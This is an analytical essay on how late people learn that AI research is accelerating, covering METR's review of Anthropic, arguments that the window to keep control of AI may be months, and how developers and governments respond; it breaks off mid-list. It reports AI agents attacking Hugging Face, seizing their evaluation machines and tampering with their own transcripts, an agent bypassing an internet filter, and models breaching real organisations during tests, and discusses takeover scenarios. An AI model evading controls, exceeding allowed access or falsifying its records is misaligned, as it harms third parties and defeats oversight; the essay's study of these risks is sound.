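METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its finding 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. Ten of those months had passed before METR's staff began work at the company on 12 August, and the assessment came out a week after they finished. A faster investigation would have saved weeks, while starting earlier could have saved months, but only if the data had been good enough by then to show a change.

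### Waiting for more models

One new model is rarely enough to show whether a trend has changed. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated how much faster its models were improving. It picked one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and compared the slopes. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two of the results. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86-fold) with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28-fold) with the breakpoint at the later Opus 4.6.

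With the later breakpoint, the new line covers only two months of progress, so a small error in one score changes its slope a lot. The scores in the post, which were read off Anthropic's graph, rise about 8 points in those two months. That would be 48 points a year, or about three times the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored close to the old trend, which made it more plausible that Mythos Preview was a one-off.

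METR's estimate in November was 1.9, almost exactly the lower of Anthropic's two figures. If METR is right, a correct number was public half a year after the change, but nobody had good reason to prefer it to 1 or 4. The models that Anthropic finished between July and October provided better evidence. The delay seems to have been six months for a hint and 13 months for a finding that a cautious official could act on.

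The faster growth of task horizons in 2024 took even longer to confirm. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months instead of every seven, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was based on only six data points. METR confirmed the faster trend in its January 2026 update, which added longer tasks. By then the trend was already between one and two years old.

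The earliest stage of an acceleration is the hardest to detect. Suppose scores usually fall within two points of the trend, and people accept that the trend has changed once scores are four points above it. At Anthropic's old rate of about 15 points a year, doubling the pace would open a four-point gap in just over three months, while a pace 1.3 times the old rate would take almost eleven. After that, observers would still have to wait for the next model.

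### Tests that stop working

METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. Even then, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task tests had begun to saturate by August, so they no longer captured further gains. Anthropic therefore became less confident in its claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

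New tests take longer to build as models improve, because METR has to time people on each task and the tasks get longer. Timing a person on a 160-hour task takes a month, even after the tasks are written and the people hired. If horizons double every four months, models would go from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months, and a test that stops at 160 hours would then stop being useful too. Faster progress would shorten how long each test is useful, but not the month people need for the longest tasks.

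### METR's review of the February risk report

Outside review adds further delay. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it unpublished supporting material. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on 8 May, nine weeks after it began and three months after Opus 4.6 came out.

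METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

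Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

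METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for three months, and there were no credible reports of it substantially automating any dangerous field of science. This evidence, which didn't exist when the model came out, made METR's conclusion more reliable. But evidence from months of public use comes too late to serve as an early warning, and there is none for a model that a company keeps to itself.

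The review did not cover Mythos Preview, which had already been out for a month when the review appeared. Similarly, METR's November review of Anthropic's August report assessed the models of 15 July. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October, before the public could read that assessment.

METR suggested that Anthropic also report algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to AI R&D. Spending figures would particularly help reduce the delay, because a company can update them without waiting for a new model or recruiting people for a survey.

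### The delays side by side

Two other cases help show the range of delays. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dated 28 October 2025, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, collected answers in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026.

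| What people measured | Date of the event or data | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic, first rough estimate | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, METR's assessment | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 13 months |
| Faster growth of task horizons | 2024 | January 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| Task horizon of Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 5 to 10 weeks |
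| Risk from Opus 4.6, METR's review | 5 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 months |
| Risk from the models of 15 July, Anthropic's report | 15 July 2026 | by 14 August 2026 | up to a month |
| Risk from the models of 15 July, METR's review | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1, METR's review | summer 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 2 to 5 months |
| AI researchers' expectations | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |

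Two of the three longest delays are mostly detection delays, because a change of trend has to continue for a while before anyone can recognise it. The third, the survey's 21 months, is a reporting delay, since AI Impacts had the answers from the start. Results for a single model took one to five months to reach the public, and independent reviews took longer than the company's own report.

The table also contains only published measurements. If a company noticed an acceleration and told nobody, the table would omit it, so typical delays may be longer than those listed.

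### Why public data showed less

While Anthropic's index rose almost twice as fast as before, the main public index, Epoch AI's index of released models, rose at almost the same rate as before. It stood at 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's September page on Astra and an earlier table. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 15 Epoch had estimated for April 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch reported strong evidence of acceleration in April 2026, but that evidence concerned the earlier speed-up from reasoning models.

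Secret models probably explain only a minor part of the difference. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4. The indices' different mix of tests may account for some of the remaining gap.

An index that tracks only the best available model can miss an acceleration at a company that is behind. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and a rival 10 points behind starts gaining 30. The rival needs eight months to catch up, and until then its acceleration doesn't affect the index. Plotting each company separately would show the change much sooner, if the rival released its models.

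Unreleased models matter more for telling a jump from a trend, and release delays can distort the public record. Anthropic's Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months later. 80,000 Hours says that Model 2 and two other internal models were better than anything the public had seen. If a company delays every model by the same amount, outsiders see its progress late but at the right speed. If each delay is longer than the last, progress looks slower than it is.

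Suppose a company's pace of progress doubles, and over the next year the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from zero to six months. At the end of that year, its newest public model is one it finished at month 6, when it had already made as much progress as it used to make in 12 months. Outsiders therefore see a year's usual progress in a year and conclude that the pace hasn't changed.

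Companies could remove this distortion by publishing the date when most of their staff gained access to each model. METR used those dates in its analysis, and a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. The dates would reveal little about how a model works. If companies published them only when they released each model, outsiders would still have to wait, but could then correct the trend.

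### What a delay costs as progress speeds up

If progress continues at its former pace, a three-month delay in measurement leaves three months of progress unmeasured. At twice that pace, the same delay leaves the equivalent of six months at the former pace unmeasured, and at ten times, thirty months. The pace may also rise during the delay. In the 18-month growth example, the first three months bring about 3.3 months of progress at the former pace, and the last three bring about 18 months' worth. At twice the former pace, the 16 weeks between 15 July and METR's review would have brought the equivalent of more than seven months of progress.

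The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first came out in January 2025. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because an annual report could not keep up.

Some laws and company policies now set shorter intervals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Under the European Commission's 2025 code of practice, signatories are to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In its policy of February 2026, Anthropic promises a risk report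 every three to six months.

The 18-month example, in which the pace reaches 2 at month 10 and 10 at month 18, shows how much the interval between reports matters. The table assumes that each report gives the exact pace on its closing date and then takes two months to prepare and review, about as long as METR's spring review took. The pace could reach 2 at any point in the reporting cycle, so the table gives the average and the worst case.

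| Reporting interval | Average wait until the next closing date | Average time left at publication | Time left in the worst case | Pace at publication after an average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 6 months | none | 6 months too late | 10 |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 months | 3.1 |
| Monthly | 0.5 months | 5.5 months | 5 months | 2.7 |

With annual reports, in half of all cases the warning arrives after the pace has reached 10. With quarterly reports it arrives four and a half months earlier on average, and monthly reports gain only one more month. Cutting the time it takes to prepare a report from two months to two weeks would gain a month and a half, so a government that already had quarterly reports should try to speed up their preparation before making them monthly.

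Monthly reports would also be of limited use for a capability index, since a developer may not have a new model to test every month. They would suit figures that change continuously, such as the share of computing power used to run AI systems as researchers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider that share, headcount and the split of R&D spending relatively easy for companies to track. Experiments that compare people with and without AI take much more effort, and their results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill.

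The work need not take many people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Repeating it every quarter would require a small permanent team at each developer. The developer's own researchers may have to spend more time than that team, because they have to collect the data and explain what it means.

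Secrecy is harder to deal with. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that developers could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, potentially as industry-wide averages. Averages would protect each company's secrets but could hide a speed-up at a single company, which is what governments most need to know about. If one of five equally weighted developers doubles its pace from 1 to 2 and the others stay at 1, the average rises only to 1.2. A government would also need the highest figure, even if the company isn't named.

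Reporting more often also doesn't help if the reports leave out the relevant numbers. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues argue that current mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or doesn't specify which indicators to report. A developer could therefore comply every quarter without disclosing how fast its AI development is progressing.

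### Letting AI do the measuring

AI can also speed up measurement, which might keep the delays from becoming more harmful. METR has already used AI to analyse much of Anthropic's data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and that AI agents can be monitored continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. As AI does more of the research, a larger share of it could be measured day to day. Shorter gaps between model generations would also help, because each new model adds a point to the curve.

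The whole delay would have to shrink as fast as the pace rises, though, to keep the hidden progress constant. A three-month delay at pace 1 would have to fall to nine days at pace 10. Suppose analysis takes one of the three months, and waiting for a model, timing people and agreeing on what to publish take the other two. If AI makes only the analysis ten times as fast, the delay falls to 2.1 months. At pace 10, that delay hides as much progress as 21 months would at pace 1.

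AI systems may be measuring themselves, as when Anthropic's models judge how much of the company's research Claude leads. They could also deliberately interfere with the measurements. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Independent checks on the logs would reduce this risk, but checks by people would bring back some of the delay.

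AI also can't shorten the time a company spends deciding what outsiders may see. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain AI companies, and cite the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors as a model. An embedded evaluator could see a new model's scores the same day as the staff, but a government would still have to wait if the evaluator needed the company's permission to share them. Anthropic made no redactions in METR's spring review, but their agreement allowed it to block publication entirely.

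## The argument that the usable window is months or weeks

In November 2026, soon after METR published its findings about Anthropic, several prominent researchers warned that people might have less than a year left to keep control of AI. Put together, the reasoning for such a short usable window has five premises:

1. People can be confident that AI research is accelerating only once the pace is well above its old level.
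2. By then, much of the time before runaway progress has passed.
3. Governments and the public learn of the acceleration later than the developers do.
4. People may lose control of AI systems before progress reaches its fastest.
5. Responses that would make a difference take months.

If all five hold, the usable window is a few months at best and may be negative. But the people who give these warnings don't all mean the same thing by them, and most are describing a risk rather than the outcome they consider most likely.

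### Who expects so little time

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when he gave three lectures in Toronto in November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures. Christiano began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, but thinks much of the risk comes later. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes a range of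 six to 18 months from his second lecture.

In Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down. These figures make a takeover within 12 months unlikely, but he argues that a risk of this size needs an immediate response.

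Christiano told his Toronto audience that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar past events to count. His own figures are at least roughly consistent with each other. He thinks a takeover would be about 50% likely if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and half of one in three is about 17%.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reported the statement in Sweden. In one of the replies Mowshowitz reprints, a person asked what would follow if people had already lost control three months earlier. In another, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use "losing control" to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. That ambiguity affects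 how warning time is calculated, because a gradual loss of influence has no single date from which to subtract the delays.

Three months after Lifland's statement is February 2027, which is also the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures model runs that match METR's estimate. A company that builds such a system doesn't immediately lose control of it, but Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably share their aims, and that letting it improve itself anyway would be extremely dangerous.

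Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these forecasts but thinks some people have gone too far. He calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027. In *AI #194*, he advises people to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. He objects equally to plans that would take too long if the crucial events came in 2027 and to plans that would fail if they came later.

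In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) describes Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the Toronto lectures, as warning that the time left to make AI safe is collapsing. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, warn that the window for action may close once an explosion begins because progress would then outpace normal policymaking. But they also mention developments that would give society more time. AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they are superhuman in general, and they might speed up safety research and the work of governments.

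Even among people who fear an AI takeover, few predict the shortest of these periods. Mother Jones calls the forecast that a government will be overthrown by May 2027 an outlier and says most of this community expects such extreme risks to be a few years away.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

The evidence that people recognise an acceleration late comes from a single case, in which METR reported the change at Anthropic when its best estimate of the pace was already about 2. But how late a warning comes depends on how much proof people ask for. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR before believing what staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. A government that had acted on Anthropic's rough estimate of April 2026 would have gained seven months, but a government willing to act on such rough evidence would also act on some false alarms.

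The premise that outsiders learn late has better evidence, since most of the measurements were published months after they were made. It is also the easiest of the five premises to change. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, although Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy. Companies can also disclose information when they sell shares. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors a few days before METR's report that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

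The claim that much of the time has already passed comes from the standard growth equation. If growth follows a gentler curve, most of that time is still ahead.

The claim about losing control early rests mainly on argument. Chan and colleagues expect that people who do less of the research will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so developers will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

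Christiano also describes how people could lose their options without any AI taking over. If a company builds a dangerous system and decides not to use it, thieves could still copy the system or the methods for building it, and the company could then no longer keep it out of use by pausing. He thinks security at the leading developers is too weak to prevent this, so he wants them to pause improvements to their algorithms before they reach that point.

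The closest thing to an observation is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, doubts that many people will accept that a similar incident with a much stronger system could snowball beyond recovery. The system might stop once it had its reward, for instance, or people might notice in time. The incident is good evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of its systems at today's pace, but weak evidence about when, or whether, such a loss would become permanent.

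As for slow responses, Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to put in place.

To see whether the conclusion follows, suppose the pace reaches 2 at month 10, the acceleration becomes clear to the developer then, and a government hears of it three months later. The table shows how many months the government then has before control is lost on each of the three growth curves used earlier.

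| How the pace rises | Months left if control ends at pace 4 | Months left if control ends at pace 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard growth equation | 2 | 5 |
| By the same percentage each month | 7 | 20 |
| By the same amount each month | 17 | 77 |

If the government needs six months to respond, it acts too late in both cases that use the standard equation. It has one month to spare if the rise is a constant percentage and control ends at pace 4, and 11 months or more in each of the other three cases. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve and the point at which control ends, and there is less evidence about those two than about the other premises.

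Earlier reporting would help most in the intermediate cases. If the government learned of the acceleration at the same time as the developer, every figure in the table would rise by three months. Under the standard equation, a six-month response would then finish two months early if control ended at pace 10, but still a month late if control ended at pace 4.

### What a window of weeks would require

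None of the forecasters quoted above gives a figure below three months. Christiano told Patel that it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or 12 months away. A window of weeks would also require high returns to research, little dependence on extra chips, and a sudden gain when AI research becomes fully automated.

The next table uses the standard growth equation to show how these assumptions interact if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at a pace of 1 and chips never limit progress.

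| Pace just after full automation | Time to pace 10 if λ−β is 0.39 (r about 1.4) | Time to pace 10 if λ−β is 1 (r about 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 2.6 months |
| 4 | 2.5 months | 4 weeks |
| 8 | 2 weeks | 5 days |

Even at high returns, progress takes about six months to run away if there is no jump in pace. If the pace jumps to 8, progress runs away within about two weeks at ordinary returns. The size of the jump therefore matters more than returns (r) over this range, but nobody has measured it.

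If the manufacturing estimate of ρ holds for AI research, a shortage of chips could limit software progress to about six times its old pace, which would rule out every row in the table. Training time is another obstacle, because five of the eight intervals are shorter than one three-month training run. In those cases, developers would need much shorter runs or large gains from adjusting existing models.

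Evidence from 2026 also counts against the most extreme version of the claim, in which research continues at its old pace until it is fully automated and then speeds up sharply. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while people still did the most important parts. If AI help raises the pace gradually, the weeks in the table would be only the last part of a warning window that began a year or more earlier.

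### Objections that progress will speed up later or more gradually

Some critics of the short-window argument think that a self-sustaining acceleration is a long way off, and others think that it will be gradual when it comes. Only the second claim directly contradicts the argument, because a distant acceleration would give people more time to prepare but could still be abrupt.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam mostly argues that runaway AI progress is a long way off. He estimates that even if AI did all the research, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

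Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop would have to become only about 1.7 times as strong, or five times as strong if labour accounts for just a third of research effort. Five times is the lower end of Naam's range, so the disagreement may be partly about how much additional labour contributes to research.

Naam's later evidence comes from real work at AI companies. In November, he calculated that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

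A forecaster who expects a short window can reply that exponential growth quickly closes such gaps, and Naam himself points out that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would disappear in about 20 months. Naam answers that the real figures inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than the test scores. The growth rate is therefore the figure to watch, but so far he has data over time for only one company.

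The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has for years made a related objection to predictions of imminent human-level AI, that the systems are too unreliable. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time gets through ten dependent steps without a mistake only about 11% of the time. People then have to check its work, and the time they have for this limits the pace.

Unreliability is less of a problem where a computer can check the result, because the developer can discard the failures. Patel's example is mathematics. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith quotes him as saying that AI quickly went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research offers similarly easy gains to a persistent enough system. Christiano agrees, and says that the mathematical advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous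 decade. He concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that persistence and numbers are enough. He reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel and finds that extra agents mainly add speed, while their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 20 agents have an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, but even a million more copies won't help if they all lack the same necessary idea. This directly challenges estimates that treat the output of OpenAI's chips as the work of millions of researchers, although Naam says the experimental data are thinner than he would like.

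Others attribute the recent acceleration to higher spending. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. According to Naam, they conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents. If the economists are right, the pace should fall back when spending growth slows.

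The expectation of gradual progress relies on bottlenecks such as chips and data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Outside such fields, AI would probably need new methods to learn from much less data, and some researchers think this will make a takeoff significantly slower than forecasts of under a year.

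Chan and colleagues accept that the limit differs between fields, but they think it constrains AI research less than most, since agents can test a change and quickly see whether it helps. Biology would depend more on slow experiments in the real world. If they are right, a shortage of data might not prevent runaway progress in AI research, but it could delay some of the abilities that would make such progress dangerous. The time until people lose control could then be longer than the time until pace 10.

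The two sides disagree less than their public statements suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone will set off runaway progress within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil says the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that better AI could keep finding ways to use the same chips and data much more efficiently. Kokotajlo leans slightly toward full automation in 2027 and thinks remaining weaknesses, such as slow learning, will then disappear fairly quickly.

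Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and his expectations differ greatly from Kokotajlo's. But they agreed that a 20% chance and a 50% chance call for much of the same preparation. A government can prepare for a short window without settling their dispute, though it might have to settle it before accepting the drawbacks of a pause, which Erdil considers premature.

### What groups of experts expect

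People who speak publicly may hold unrepresentative views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with a wider group of 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, what might limit it, what evidence would change the participants' minds, and how companies and governments should respond.

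Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly begin one day, because it seemed much more gradual to him.

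Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Seventeen participants also expected companies to keep more of their best research systems to themselves, which would lengthen the reporting delay. Among only the 20 who gave a clear answer about public release, half expected companies to keep such systems internal and a fifth expected companies to release them.

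One participant suggested watching for the moment when AI makes researchers ten times as productive. In polls a year later, staff at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The polls are too weak to show that AI has reached the milestone, but it is rare for someone to name an indicator before the results come in.

The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten participants came through recommendations and the professional network of an AI safety training programme. A single author developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues therefore make no claim about a consensus.

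*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a larger standing panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median for people with strong forecasting records was 2047. To meet the survey's definition, AI has to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research well before that, so the panel's dates are compatible with a much earlier acceleration. The dates also don't show how long beforehand the signs would appear, and even a late arrival could come with little warning.

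Both surveys predate METR's findings about Anthropic, which changed many forecasts. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

More fundamentally, nobody has observed runaway AI progress, so no expert has a record of predicting it. Averaging many opinions cancels out individual errors but leaves the errors that everyone shares. It is also unclear which group to trust when they disagree. Researchers at AI companies see more of the evidence, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Surveys are therefore more useful for finding out what people disagree about, and what evidence would change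 their minds, than for estimating the length of the window.

Many people will probably overstate what an uneventful 2027 shows. If someone is undecided between Christiano's figure of 10% for a takeover within a year and a sceptic's figure of 1%, a year without a takeover should lower their confidence in Christiano's figure only from 50% to about 48%. Whether full automation arrives in 2027 is a better test, because the forecasts differ more. If Kokotajlo gives it slightly better than even odds and a sceptic gives it 5%, a year without it should lower an undecided person's confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast from 50% to about a third, provided everyone has agreed beforehand on what counts as full automation.

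## How fast developers and governments have responded

The short-window argument depends on the assumption that any response strong enough to matter takes months. Laws have taken years, but in 2026 AI companies halted parts of their own work within days or weeks of learning about a serious incident. Faster AI progress is a different kind of warning from an incident because nothing visibly goes wrong. The only test so far of how people respond to it came in the weeks around METR's report on Anthropic.

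Responding to a problem involves learning of it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The detection and reporting delays cover the first step, so the response delay covers only the last two.

### Developers after incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

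The decision to pause therefore took at most 29 days, and probably fewer, because the pause had already begun when OpenAI announced it. Outsiders had much less time to judge whether the pause was long enough. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, dates METR's independent investigation of the agents to 26 August, two days before OpenAI restarted the run.

OpenAI acted faster in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed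 US government websites. If that is right, the response took weeks or months, not five days.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests of hacking ability that went back to April. The problem may have gone unnoticed for up to 16 weeks. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and disclosed the breaches a week later. Three days before the halt, OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and that finding may have prompted Anthropic to check its tests.

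Each of these pauses followed a specific event that everyone could agree was bad. The company controlled the activity that had caused the harm and could stop it without asking anyone. None followed a change in the pace of AI progress, so they show how fast a developer can stop but not whether it would stop because of a trend.

### Governments and legislation

Governments often learn of incidents late. The Australian government learned of the 18 June 2026 breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days later, on 10 September. A hearing followed fairly quickly, on 6 October, but a hearing only gathers information, so any resulting measure would have taken longer.

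Laws are much slower. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. By comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies within four years.

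American states have moved faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 became law in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028.

| Case | Learning | Deciding | Taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 7 to 9 days | up to 29 days | at once |
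| OpenAI, agent of 20 September | within the 5 days | up to 5 days | at once |
| Anthropic, breaches during tests | up to 16 weeks | within the 16 weeks | at once |
| Australia, Medicare breach | 84 days | hearing after 26 days | no dated measure |
| EU AI Act | no single warning | 39 months | 24 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | no single warning | 9½ months | 12½ months |
| Illinois SB 315 | no single warning | not counted | at least 17 months |

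For the laws, deciding starts when someone formally proposes the bill. This understates the delay, since people had been asking for rules before then.

Even a law in force may not slow AI progress. The EU can restrict or recall a model that a company has put on the market, but its power over a model used only for the company's own research is less clear. The laws in New York and Illinois mainly require safety plans, reports and audits.

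Voluntary agreements can be reached within weeks. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel through which it and China would report AI incidents to each other. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) welcomes both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord was quick partly because it has no legal force, so a company could sign it and remain free to ignore it later, when following it might be expensive.

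### The weeks around METR's report

When METR published its report on 5 November 2026, Anthropic had already prepared for a finding of faster progress. Its safety policy includes an early warning threshold, and according to 80,000 Hours, the company planned to have taken specific steps to protect and monitor its AI development by the time it reached that threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could reach the trigger. One model could become able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could help to double the company's pace of progress. To count as a doubling, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest progress it has ever sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further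 acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but has not yet observed it.

The decision came out in documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might recognise an acceleration only after it had occurred.
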